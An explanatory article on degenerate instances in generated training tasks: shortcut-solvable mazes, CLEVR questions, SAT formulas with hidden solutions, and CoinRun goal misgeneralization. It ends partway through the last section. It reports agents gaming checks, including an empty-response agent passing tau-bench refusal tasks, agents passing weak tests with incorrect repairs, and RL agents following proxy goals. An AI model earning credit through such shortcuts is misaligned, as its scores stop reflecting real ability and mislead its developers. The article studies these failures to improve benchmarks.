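# Degenerate instances in procedurally generated environments and the shortcuts they teach

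## What is a degenerate instance?

In AI training and testing, a degenerate instance is a task that an agent can solve without the skill the task was designed to require. For example, a maze meant to require route planning is degenerate if the goal lies straight ahead of the starting square. Such tasks are usually accidental products of task generators, which are programs or language models that produce tasks in bulk from random numbers, rules or prompts. An agent that earns rewards on degenerate instances may learn a habit that fails when a task does require the skill, and a test that contains them gives agents credit for abilities they lack.

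### Rewards, policies and generators

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people from AI labs and from the firms that build training tasks for them, describe how this works for language models. The model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code or clicking buttons. It makes an attempt, and a grader gives the attempt a score, called the *reward*. An automatic grader, such as a test suite or a rule, is called a *verifier*. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the strategies behind high-scoring attempts more likely.

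An agent's *policy* is its way of choosing what to do next. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), formally defines a policy as a mapping from the history so far (the agent's observations, actions and rewards) to probabilities over its next action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. This objective has no term for skill, so it doesn't favour a policy that plans over one that follows the left-hand wall if both collect the same rewards on the training mazes.

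An *instance* is one concrete task, such as one maze or one bug to fix. In games it is usually called a *level*. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), an instance for agents that type commands into a computer terminal has four parts: a written instruction, a software environment in a set starting state, a reference solution and a verifier. The agent works from the instruction and the environment and never sees the reference solution or the verifier.

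Generators make different instances from different *seeds*. A seed is usually a number that fixes every random choice, so the same seed always gives the same maze. Developers also call an existing task a seed when a generator rewrites it into further tasks.

Developers generate tasks because agents need more of them than people can reasonably write. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on 16 simple video games with algorithmically generated levels, using 100 to 100,000 levels for training. Agents that trained on few levels did well on those and much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In another experiment, the training levels always came in the same order. The agents became competent at the first several, but testing them with the order shuffled showed that they had learned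 almost nothing about the games in general.

Cost is another reason to generate tasks automatically. The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a task for a language-model agent at $200 to $2,000. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a language model extend 639 existing terminal tasks over 15 rounds, which produced 37,484 new tasks at about five cents each. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) note in *AutoGym* that fixed collections also become less useful over time, because models improve until nearly all of them pass and the tasks are increasingly likely to have leaked into training data. DeepSeek's report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes pipelines that generate reinforcement-learning tasks automatically in batches. At such volumes, no person reads every task before an agent trains on it.

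### The cube to the right of the sphere

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) gives an early and careful treatment of what can go wrong. It presents a generated set of questions about pictures that tests visual reasoning. Each picture shows between three and ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in various colours, sizes and materials. The generator draws a random scene, picks a question template, fills in the blanks, and computes the answer by running a small program on its description of the scene. For the question "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" the program finds the sphere, collects everything to the right of it, keeps the cubes, checks that exactly one is left, and reads off its colour.

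Suppose the scene has one sphere with a red cube and a blue cube both to its right. The program reaches its check with two cubes, so the question has no single correct answer. Johnson and colleagues call such a question *ill-posed*. Now suppose the scene has one sphere and only one cube, which is green and to the sphere's right. The program returns "green", which is correct. But a system that looks for a cube and names its colour also answers "green", without finding the sphere or checking what is to its right. This question is *degenerate*, because it can be answered correctly without using the reference to the sphere. That reference would matter if the scene had, for example, a red cube on the sphere's left and a blue one on its right.

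Under the CLEVR criterion, a question is degenerate if part of its wording is unnecessary for picking out the object. This criterion misses some questions that can be answered by a shortcut. In another of the paper's examples, the scene contains a grey cylinder and two brown cubes, one of them behind the cylinder, and the question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" Because there are two cubes, "the cube" alone does not identify one, so every word is necessary and the question does not count as degenerate. But both cubes are brown, so a system that names the colour of either one will answer correctly.

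Johnson and colleagues measured this. For each question, they searched for the shortest cut-down version of its program that still gave the same answer on the scene, and called the length of that version the question's effective size. On questions about an object's attributes, the accuracy of the models they tested showed no visible relation to the question's full length, but it fell as effective size grew. I think this is good evidence for judging instances by how well simple strategies do on them.

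*CinePile* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions about film clips written largely by language models, takes that behavioural approach. The paper calls a question degenerate when the answer is implicit in the question, as in "What is the color of the pink house?" It lists separately the questions that general knowledge can answer, such as what a bartender is using a shaker for. To find both kinds, it gives three language models the question and the five answer options without the video or dialogue, and treats the question as weak if several models still choose correctly. Luck explains little of this agreement, since three models guessing at random would all be right on about one question in 125. The procedure does not distinguish implicit answers from educated guesses, but it hardly needs to, because both kinds of question can be answered without watching the clip.

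*CinePile* then rewrote the weak questions and repaired about 90% of them. Of those it could not repair, it removed roughly 80 from the test set but left about 4,500 in the training set because it considered them "harmless" there. It offers no experiment to support this.

Research on open-ended game generation uses "degenerate" more loosely. In *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024), a generator of physics puzzles, the "degenerate cases" include levels with nothing to control, levels that are solved even if the agent does nothing, and levels that are impossible to solve. Grouping these together is useful for filtering out useless levels, but less useful for studying what agents learn, because a level that never gives a reward cannot reinforce a shortcut.

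### A working definition

An instance is degenerate, relative to a target skill and a set of *baseline policies*, if at least one of those policies earns full credit on it. Baseline policies are deliberately simple strategies that lack the skill.

For example, a generator might place an agent and a goal at random on two different cells of an empty n×n grid, where the target skill is planning a route that includes a turn. The baseline policy walks straight to the goal if the goal is in the agent's row or column, and otherwise stays put. The instances it solves are degenerate because they don't require planning a turn. Of the n² − 1 cells where the goal can be, n − 1 are in the agent's row and n − 1 are in its column, so the probability that an instance is degenerate is 2(n − 1)/(n² − 1) = 2/(n + 1). This is 20% on a 9×9 grid and a third on a 5×5 grid.

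An easy instance is not necessarily degenerate. If the goal is one step diagonally from the agent, the solution takes two moves and almost any trained agent will find it, but the straight-line walker still fails, so the instance is not degenerate. An agent's *solve rate*, the fraction of its attempts at an instance that succeed, may be 100% because the agent has mastered turning or because no turn was necessary, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart. How hard an instance looks isn't much of a guide either. Noronha and colleagues observe that when a language model writes a task in a single pass, the difficulty is largely cosmetic, and models of similar ability solve the task despite its convoluted phrasing.

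In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply something close to the working definition. Their generator makes puzzles where the agent draws a path across a grid and must learn by trial and error which hidden rules a valid path obeys. They discard levels that can be solved by greedy strategies or by rules of thumb that ignore the hidden rule, and they prune as "degenerate" any rule that only checks the path's length. Such filters, together with a limit on the number of solutions, removed 97% of candidate levels and left 760.

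Ning and colleagues also test random play. A random policy has some chance of solving almost any solvable instance, so "earns full credit" in the definition has to mean "earns it often enough". They compute the exact probability that random play solves a level and reject levels where it exceeds a fixed threshold. On the 9×9 grid, a policy that cannot see the goal, picks one of four directions and walks to the wall succeeds on a quarter of its attempts at any lined-up instance. Whether this policy alone makes the instance degenerate depends on the developer's threshold.

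Which instances count as degenerate also depends on the choice of baselines. Adding a baseline can only enlarge the class, and an instance that no baseline has solved so far may be solved by the next one. For example, one CLEVR question asks about the purple cube in front of the yellow metal sphere, and it passes the generator's own check. But the picture has only one purple cube in its front half, so a system can ignore the sphere and look there. Johnson and colleagues caught such questions afterwards by rerunning each question's program with "in front of the sphere" replaced by "in the front half of the image", and likewise for the other directions, to see whether the answer changed.

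Looking in the front half of the image is a *shortcut*, a strategy that succeeds on generated instances without the target skill but fails where the skill is needed. Johnson and colleagues compare such strategies to Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Degenerate instances are those on which a shortcut works. In games, researchers look for the opposite, *distinguishing levels*, on which an agent can lose reward by pursuing the wrong goal.

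Every baseline must also lack the skill. If the set includes a competent planner, every solvable maze becomes degenerate and the label is useless. Withholding an input is the safest way to avoid this, since a model that never received the film cannot understand it. It is harder to judge whether a rule of thumb lacks the skill. On an empty grid, for example, a policy can solve every instance by walking along its row to the goal's column and then along that column. If the target skill is planning a turn, this policy arguably has it and should not be a baseline. But the policy is a fair baseline when the target skill is finding a way around walls, and in that case every instance from a generator of empty grids is degenerate.

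In real datasets, too, whether an instance is degenerate depends on what the dataset is meant to test. *CLEVR_HYP* (Sampat, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) pairs each CLEVR-style picture with a sentence describing an imagined change, such as painting the small green ball cyan, and asks about the scene after the change. It excludes any question that has the same answer before and after. Such a question may be sound by CLEVR's standards and require a good deal of visual reasoning, but it doesn't test whether a system understands the sentence, which is the new dataset's purpose, because the system can answer correctly without reading it.

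Terminal tasks give a current example. Huang and colleagues told agents how many turns they had, where a turn is one batch of commands followed by a look at the output, and cut them off at the limit. Of the synthetic tasks that their main test model could solve, it solved 94% within three turns. In many of them, the agent wrote every command in its first turn and never read any output. These one-turn tasks are degenerate if the target skill is sustaining a long interaction and adjusting to what the computer reports, as a developer implies by selling or publishing them as "long-horizon". They may be fine if the target skill is knowing which commands do the job.

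### Unsolvable, ill-posed and badly graded instances

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a trustworthy test. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the target capability. Outcome validity requires that a pass from the verifier indicates success. A degenerate instance violates the "only if" in task validity because agents without the capability can also solve it.

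An *unsolvable* instance violates the "if". In a maze whose walls seal off the goal, no agent, however skilled, can honestly earn full credit. An *ill-posed* instance has no single correct answer, or its statement doesn't match its verifier. For example, a maze may have two exits and the instruction "reach the exit", but a verifier that accepts only one of them. A skilled agent may fail such an instance through no fault of its own.

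The terminal-task generator of Li, Shi and colleagues has an acceptance condition against each of these faults. The reference solution must pass the verifier in a fresh copy of the environment, which rules out unsolvable tasks. Every requirement the verifier checks must appear in the instruction or be inferable from the files, which rules out hidden demands. A degenerate task can easily satisfy both conditions. For example, a request to create an empty file is solvable and fully specified, even if the developer meant it to test an elaborate skill. Li, Shi and colleagues therefore run a separate audit for shortcuts.

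A lenient verifier is a different fault from a degenerate instance. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair real software, and tests check the repairs. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, for 5.2% of its tasks, agents had passed the tests with incorrect repairs. The bugs may have been hard to fix, but the tests were too weak to catch the errors. Read literally, the working definition would also cover these tasks once someone added a baseline policy that exploits the weak tests. To separate the two faults, the definition should apply only where the baseline's output is correct, as when a system correctly answers "green" about the only cube in a picture.

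That distinction is not always clear. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and its airline section includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passes these tasks and scores 38% on the airline section, ahead of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The customer's request is impossible, but the instance is solvable, because an agent can look up the fare rules, decline, and earn full credit honestly.

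Whether the instance is degenerate depends on whether the empty response is a correct output. If success means only that the booking stays unchanged, doing nothing succeeds and the instance is degenerate. If success includes telling the customer that the ticket cannot be changed, the error is in the verifier, which accepts silence as a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues classify the case under task validity because the silent agent has no knowledge of ticketing rules. A developer could instead fix the verifier by making it require a refusal that cites the right rule, without changing the customer's request.

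## Why do task generators produce so many of them?

Developers of task generators set parameters such as the size of a grid, the number of rooms or the number of rules in a puzzle, but they usually can't set difficulty directly. Difficulty depends on how the randomly chosen pieces fit together, and many random combinations have either no solution or an obvious one. Making the instances larger often doesn't make these cases rarer and can make them more common. Developers can guarantee a solution by choosing it first and building the instance around it, but this tends to leave clues that a solver can follow without using the target skill.

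### Random placement

*AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) uses a simulated maze with 20 rooms and no doors. The agent earns reward for every moment it spends close to a movable box. If the box is in another room, the agent has to use a ramp to climb onto the walls and balance along them. The generator places the agent, the box and the ramps at random. In about 7% of the levels, the agent starts in the same room as the box and only has to walk over to it. In another 7%, it starts in a room with a ramp but no box. In the remaining 86%, it starts with neither and cannot earn any reward.

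If the target skill is using the ramp, the levels where the agent can walk to the box are degenerate. They make up 7% of all levels, but a developer who removed every unsolvable level would raise their share to 50%.

Kanitscheider and Edwards deliberately designed the maze so that few levels would be solvable, to see whether a second model that chooses the levels would learn to avoid the impossible ones. These figures are therefore not typical of generators, but the arithmetic behind the 7% applies widely. In a maze with 20 rooms of equal size, two things placed independently end up in the same room 5% of the time, and more often if the rooms differ in size. Nobody chooses this share, which follows from the number of rooms, just as the share of lined-up goals on an empty grid follows from the grid's width.

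Placing walls at random gives even worse results. *Procedural Content Generation using Neuroevolution and Novelty Search for Diverse Video Game Levels* (Beukman, Cleghorn and James, 2022) used purely random levels as a baseline for its own generator. Each maze tile was wall or empty with equal probability, and a maze counted as solvable if a path of empty tiles joined the top left corner to the bottom right. Only one of the 500 mazes generated (0.2%) was solvable. For a simplified version of *Super Mario Bros.*, with tiles again chosen uniformly, 8% of levels were solvable.

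A known result about random grids helps explain the maze figure. If an agent can move in four directions, the connected patches of empty tiles on a large grid stay small until about 59% of the tiles are empty. Above that point, they quickly merge into one region that spans the grid. Suppose a developer varies the share of empty tiles evenly from 0 to 100% to get an even spread of difficulty. Most mazes below 59% will be sealed off, and those far above it will be open fields that an agent can cross by heading for the far corner. Mazes that require real route-finding come from a fairly narrow band in between.

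One remedy is to train the generator. Beukman and colleagues evolved small neural networks that lay out levels tile by tile, and rewarded them for making levels that are solvable and different from one another. All of the networks' mazes and 98% of their Mario levels were solvable. For the other trained or evolved generators in the comparison, the share of solvable levels ranged from 70% to 100%.

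But solvable levels can easily be trivial. Beukman and colleagues also measured difficulty by how many locations a standard path-finding algorithm explores unnecessarily. On this measure their mazes averaged 0.06, against 0.16 to 0.21 for the other trained or evolved generators, although their result varied a lot between runs. An older genetic algorithm produced Mario levels that were all solvable but fairly flat, with no jumps or platforms, so roughly the same run solved most of them. An empty field passes any test of solvability, so a developer who optimises for solvability alone is likely to replace unsolvable levels with degenerate ones.

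The problem gets worse when a generator draws the instruction as well as the level. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025), a level is a grid of one to six rooms containing coloured keys, balls, squares and doors. An instruction is a sequence of one to five steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. The generator picks each step from 889 possibilities, most of which refer to something a given level doesn't contain. When it drew levels and instructions independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, or 3.9% when instructions could branch into alternative routes. When it restricted the instruction to objects in the level, these figures rose to 83.4% and 84.8%. They did not reach 100% because an object can be present but out of reach, like a key behind a locked door.

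Independent sampling also skews the few solvable pairs toward short instructions, because each extra step may require something the level doesn't contain. In the largest and fullest levels, 30.9% of one-step instructions were solvable, compared with 10.6% of two-step and 0.6% of five-step instructions. Averaged over all the level sizes that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues report, roughly three quarters of the solvable pairs had one-step instructions, even though the generator drew all five lengths equally often. When instructions were restricted to the level's objects, that share was about a fifth.

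A one-step instruction is degenerate if the target skill is carrying out instructions in order, because it doesn't require that skill. Sampling levels and instructions independently and then discarding the unsolvable pairs would give a training set of mostly degenerate tasks. Generating each instruction to fit its level avoids most of this.

Developers also tend to assume that raising a parameter raises the difficulty. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the obvious parameter is the number of boxes. *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban* (Yang, Preuss and Plaat, 2021) reports that the shortest solutions for its instances averaged 6.52 moves with one box, 12.14 with two and 11.62 with three. Solution length is a rough measure of difficulty, and the three-box set had only 60 instances. Still, ordering these puzzles by number of boxes would not have ordered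 them by how much planning they need.

### Larger instances

Random logic problems show most clearly that a problem's size doesn't determine its difficulty, because researchers have studied them for decades and can calculate many of their properties. A *3-SAT* formula is a list of *clauses*, each containing three *literals*. A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. For example, the clause "x or not-y or z" rules out only the combination where x is false, y is true and z is false. The task is to find values that satisfy every clause, or to decide whether any exist. A random generator picks three variables for each clause and negates each with probability one half. Its main parameter is the ratio r of clauses to variables.

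Any fixed assignment of values satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and rn clauses has on average 2ⁿ × (7/8)^(rn) solutions. As n grows, this average approaches zero if r is above 5.19, so almost no large formula above that ratio has a solution. Most large formulas are already unsatisfiable above a ratio of about 4.26, but the average stays high until 5.19 because a few formulas have enormous numbers of solutions.

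Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, did the classic work on where the hard formulas lie. In a later study, the same three researchers ran a standard search procedure on formulas with different ratios. According to *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF*, which describes their curves, the search effort is very low below the critical ratio, climbs steeply at it, and soon falls again above it. Gent and Walsh, in *The SAT Phase Transition*, found the same easy-hard-easy pattern in the median difficulty of several other classes of random formula. However, Gent and Walsh (1996) report regions where formulas are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard.

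An easy formula need not be degenerate, so we need to know which simple policies solve the easy ones. One candidate is the *Unit Clause* rule, which starts by making a random literal true. If some clause then has only one undecided literal that could still satisfy it, the rule makes that literal true as well. When no choices are forced, it picks another literal at random, and it never reverses a choice. *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, 2005) recounts earlier proofs that this rule has a fixed chance of solving a random formula, however large, as long as the ratio is below 8/3. More careful rules of the same kind work up to a ratio of at least 3.52. If the target skill is searching and backing out of mistakes, then many formulas below these ratios are degenerate.

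A different shortcut works when the task is only to decide whether a solution exists. A policy can divide the number of clauses by the number of variables and answer "yes" if the ratio is below the critical value of 4.26, without reading the clauses themselves. If a generator draws the ratio uniformly between 1 and 10, only about one formula in nine falls within 0.5 of the critical value, and on large formulas outside that band the policy is nearly always right. The switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable gets sharper as formulas grow, so the shortcut is more reliable on larger instances.

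Growth causes a more serious fault in the standard random models of *constraint satisfaction* problems. Each variable takes one of m values, and each constraint lists pairs of values that two variables cannot take together. In exam timetabling, for example, the variables are exams, the values are time slots, and a constraint might stop two exams from sharing a slot. The standard generators choose which pairs of variables to constrain, then for each constraint forbid a fraction p of the m² possible pairs of values, chosen at random.

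Suppose one constraint happens to make slot 3 for the history exam incompatible with every slot for the maths exam. The history exam can never use slot 3, so Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (2001) call that value *flawed* in *Random Constraint Satisfaction*. If all of the history exam's slots are flawed, perhaps because of different exams, then history is a *flawed variable* and the instance has no solution. A team led by Achlioptas had earlier proved that when p is at least 1/m, almost every instance contains a flawed variable once the number of variables is large enough.

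A value is flawed only if a single constraint forbids all m pairs that contain it. If the generator forbids exactly pm² pairs per constraint and p is below 1/m, each constraint forbids fewer than m pairs, so no value can be flawed.

Gent and colleagues worked out how large an instance must be before flawed variables become a concern. In one of their examples, each variable has 10 values, every two variables share a constraint, and each constraint forbids half of all value pairs. A given constraint makes a given value flawed with a probability of about 1 in 1,700. With 1,000 variables, each value is subject to 999 constraints, so its probability of being flawed rises to about 45%. If the ten values of a variable are treated as independent, the probability that all of them are flawed is about 1 in 3,100. The chance of at least one flawed variable among the 1,000 is then about 27%.

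They checked the estimate by generating instances. At 200 variables, none of a million instances had a flawed variable. At 500 variables, 0.05% of instances had at least one. The share was 27% at 1,000 variables, 75% at 1,200 and 100% at 1,500. A developer who tested this generator at 200 variables would find it sound, but it would be useless at 1,500, even with every other setting unchanged.

The effect depends heavily on how many constraints each variable has. When Gent and colleagues kept the average at 19 constraints per variable, they found no flawed variables even in instances with 4,000, and they estimated that an instance would need more than 10¹⁷ variables before flaws became noticeable. They surveyed papers from four conference series between 1994 and 1997. Every paper with experiments on random constraint problems had used at least some settings to which the theorem applies, but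 mostly with a few hundred variables or fewer, so the flaws probably affected few of the published results.

Whether an instance with a flawed variable is unsolvable or degenerate depends on the task. No agent can succeed if the task is to produce a solution. But if it is to decide whether one exists, the correct answer is "no", and an agent can find it by checking each variable against its neighbours. This takes time proportional to the size of the problem and requires no search over combinations, so a policy that does only this check earns full credit.

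Gent and colleagues fixed the fault with a generator that puts a little structure into each constraint, and proved that its instances are not trivially insoluble for values of p up to one half. *Consistency and Random Constraint Satisfaction Models* (2011) similarly uses a generator that never forbids certain value pairs, so every value has a compatible partner across every constraint. Such repairs can have drawbacks. Achlioptas's team had proposed an alternative that draws forbidden pairs from the whole problem at once, and it behaves well as instances grow. But Gent and colleagues point out that with 20 variables and 10 values, forbidding only about 5% of the pairs is enough to put a constraint between every two variables, so researchers cannot use this method to make small problems with few, tight constraints.

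### Hidden solutions

Many fast solvers look for a solution but cannot prove that none exists. When such a solver fails on a random formula, nobody can tell whether the solver was too weak or the formula had no solution. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore note that checking with an exhaustive solver greatly limits the size and difficulty of the formulas one can use. The natural alternative is to choose a solution first and generate only clauses that it satisfies.

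Developers of other kinds of task work backwards from a solution for the same reason, and the solution often leaves a trace in the task. PhantomWiki, which generates questions about fictional people, has a bias in the position of its answers, and some synthetic coding tasks leave the solution where the agent can find it. For 3-SAT, one can calculate the trace exactly.

Let A be the hidden assignment, which gives every variable a random value. For each clause, the generator picks three variables at random and decides which to negate. Each resulting literal agrees with A if A makes it true and disagrees otherwise, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of agreement. A makes the clause false only when all three literals disagree, so the generator excludes that pattern and chooses uniformly among the other seven.

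Over all eight patterns, 12 of the 24 literals agree with the hidden solution A. All three literals in the excluded pattern disagree with A, so removing it leaves 12 agreeing literals out of 21. Each literal therefore agrees with A with probability 4/7, or about 57%.

A crude policy can exploit that slight tilt. For each variable, it counts how often the variable appears plain and how often negated, sets the variable to match the more common form, and breaks ties at random. This *majority vote* never checks whether its choices are compatible.

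At ratio r, a variable appears in 3r clauses on average. The expected surplus of agreeing over disagreeing appearances is 3r × (4/7 − 3/7) = 3r/7. In a large formula, the two counts behave like independent Poisson variables with means 12r/7 and 9r/7, so the standard deviation of the surplus is √(3r). By the normal approximation, the vote is right with probability Φ(√(3r)/7), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding clauses therefore makes the hidden solution easier to recover, even though it would be expected to make the formula harder. At the critical ratio of 4.26, √(3r)/7 is 0.51 and the vote recovers about 70% of the variables, compared with about 87% at a ratio of 20 and about 99% at a ratio of 100.

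This does not yet make the formulas degenerate by the working definition, since an assignment with even a few wrong variables usually violates some clauses and earns no credit. With 1,000 variables, the vote gets about 300 wrong at the critical ratio and about 7 wrong at a ratio of 100. The ratio would have to reach roughly 300 before the vote recovered all 1,000 variables in 99% of formulas. But a policy can start from the vote's assignment and then repair the clauses that are still violated.

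Local search does something like this even without the vote. A solver such as WalkSAT starts from a random assignment and flips one variable at a time, partly at random and partly to reduce the number of violated clauses. Suppose its current assignment agrees with A on a fraction α of the variables. For any three variables, the current assignment violates exactly one pattern of literals. The generator could have produced that pattern unless the current assignment matches A on all three variables, which has probability α³. The share of violated clauses is therefore (1 − α³)/7, which is 12.5% when α is one half, as it is for a random start, and 11.9% when α is 55%. Every step towards the hidden solution reduces the number of violations on average, so the solver can move towards it by reducing violations.

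Achlioptas and colleagues measured the effect at a ratio of 4.25. The median number of flips that WalkSAT needed grew roughly as n^2.8 on ordinary random formulas, where n is the number of variables, and as n^1.3 on formulas with one hidden solution. At these rates, ten times as many variables means about 600 times as many flips on ordinary formulas, but only 20 times as many on formulas with a hidden solution. They tested zChaff, a solver that searches exhaustively, at ratios from 20 to 60, where ordinary formulas are almost certainly unsatisfiable. zChaff needed between a hundred and a hundred thousand times fewer decisions when the formula had one hidden solution.

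A trace only helps a solver that uses it. Satz, another exhaustive solver, always tries "false" before "true", regardless of the clauses. Its median effort differed by less than a factor of five between ordinary formulas and formulas with one hidden solution.

Achlioptas and colleagues repaired the generator by making it reject clauses violated by A's opposite, the assignment that reverses every value, as well as those violated by A. This removes the pattern in which all three literals agree with A. Of the six remaining patterns, three have one agreeing literal and three have two, so 9 of the 18 literals agree with A. Each literal now agrees with A with probability 1/2, and the majority vote does no better than guessing.

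The slope that guided local search also disappears around a random start, because the opposite pulls toward the two hidden solutions cancel out. The share of violated clauses becomes (1 − α³ − (1 − α)³)/6, which is the same for α and 1 − α and is flat at α = 1/2. Going from 50% to 55% agreement now lowers the share only from 12.5% to 12.4%, and going to 45% lowers it by the same amount.

In the experiments, formulas with two hidden solutions were about as hard for WalkSAT as ordinary random formulas of the same size, and below the critical ratio the running-time curves coincide. They were also almost as hard as ordinary formulas for zChaff. When Achlioptas and colleagues started WalkSAT from an assignment that already agreed with one of the two hidden solutions on 75% of the variables, the number of flips grew only as n^1.3, the same as with a single hidden solution. A random start would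 almost never agree that closely, but on a formula with one hidden solution, the majority vote matches the solution on about 70% of the variables just by counting.

The repair guarantees that a solution exists and that single literals carry no information about it, but not that the formula is hard. Achlioptas and colleagues conjecture that simple backtracking solvers need exponential time on these formulas at the same ratios as on ordinary ones, but do not prove it. In their tests, a solver called Survey Propagation handled formulas with 10,000 variables and two hidden solutions up to a ratio of about 4.8, which includes the critical region. Between ratios of 5.3 and 6.3, formulas with two hidden solutions were slightly easier for WalkSAT than formulas with one. This may be because they have exponentially more solutions in total, but that does not explain why the effect appears only in that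 range.

The repair also leaves a trace in pairs of literals. In an ordinary random formula, two literals from the same clause both agree or both disagree with a given assignment half of the time. In the repaired formulas, this happens for the hidden assignment in only two of the six patterns, or a third of the time. Each clause therefore still gives some evidence about how the hidden values of its variables relate to one another. A vote on each variable cannot use this evidence, and two given variables in a large formula rarely share a clause. But a solver that combined the evidence along chains of clauses could in principle make progress, and it would have more evidence to combine as the ratio of clauses to variables rose.

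Finally, every formula from either generator has a solution. This is harmless when the task is to find one, but if a developer reuses the formulas to ask whether a solution exists, an agent that always answers "yes" will get full marks. The developer therefore has to mix in unsatisfiable formulas. If those come from the ordinary random generator at a high ratio and the satisfiable ones are built around a single hidden solution, an agent can tell the two groups apart by checking whether the signs are lopsided.

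## What do agents learn from degenerate mazes and games?

When a generator always puts the reward in the same place, agents tend to learn to go to that place rather than look for the reward. Researchers have shown this by training agents on such levels and then moving the reward. Adding some levels with the reward elsewhere can prevent the problem, but the share needed has ranged from about 1% to 10% across games. Agents can also memorize a route for each level, but that shortcut disappears when they train on enough levels.

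### The coin and the cheese

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the far left of a generated level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a single coin at the far right. Touching a hazard ends the level, and only the coin gives a reward. If the target skill is finding and collecting coins, the coin's fixed position makes every level degenerate, because a policy can earn the full reward by reaching the right-hand end without looking for the coin. The fixed position does no harm if the target skill is getting past hazards.

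In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested which of these skills agents learn. They trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end. Then they put the coin in random accessible places. The agents still got past the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

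An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that chose at random between moving right and jumping right collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding hazards. In one of their examples, it jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin is in plain view behind the agent.

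Langosco and colleagues used a stricter baseline, based on how often an agent would run through an invisible coin by chance. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin probably attracted them weakly.

In another test, the wall at the end of the level was replaced with one that the agent could pass through. The agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it, so "keep moving right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". The training method also uses a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, where the coin had been in training, and barely changed when the coin was present. A single training run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, moving right in the agent's behaviour and touching the wall in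 the critic's estimates.

The maze experiment had the same design. A mouse had to reach a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in random places, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. CoinRun agents seem to need less variation in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere.

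Agents can also learn shortcuts that don't involve a location. In another maze game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it makes sense to pick up every key, then tested them on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

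### Why "goal misgeneralization"?

An agent can fail on unfamiliar levels because it loses its skills and, for example, gets stuck or runs into monsters. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalization. The CoinRun agent kept its skills but used them to reach the wrong place, which they call *goal misgeneralization*. "Run to the end" is a *proxy goal*, meaning that it leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal on the training levels but not elsewhere.

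The name also distinguishes this problem from reward misspecification, where a developer rewards the wrong thing and the agent scores well by doing it. In CoinRun the reward was correct throughout. The agent earned it only by reaching the coin, and scored badly once the coin had moved.

"Goal" here describes behaviour, without implying anything about what goes on inside the network. Langosco and colleagues define it by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either a goal-seeking agent produced the path, or a "device" did, meaning a policy that simply reacts to what is in front of it. If the reward is low and the goal-seeking explanation fits better, the agent has misgeneralized its goal.

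They checked this definition on artificial paths in a 20×20 grid. Paths that went efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent, compared with about 0.07 for paths from a policy that knew one fixed route and otherwise wandered at random. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun and the mazes the label is based on watching where the agents go.

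### Distinguishing levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes when training permits this. It first sorts levels by whether following a proxy goal can lower the agent's return. A policy's *return* on a level is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so training on this level cannot discourage an agent from heading for the corner.

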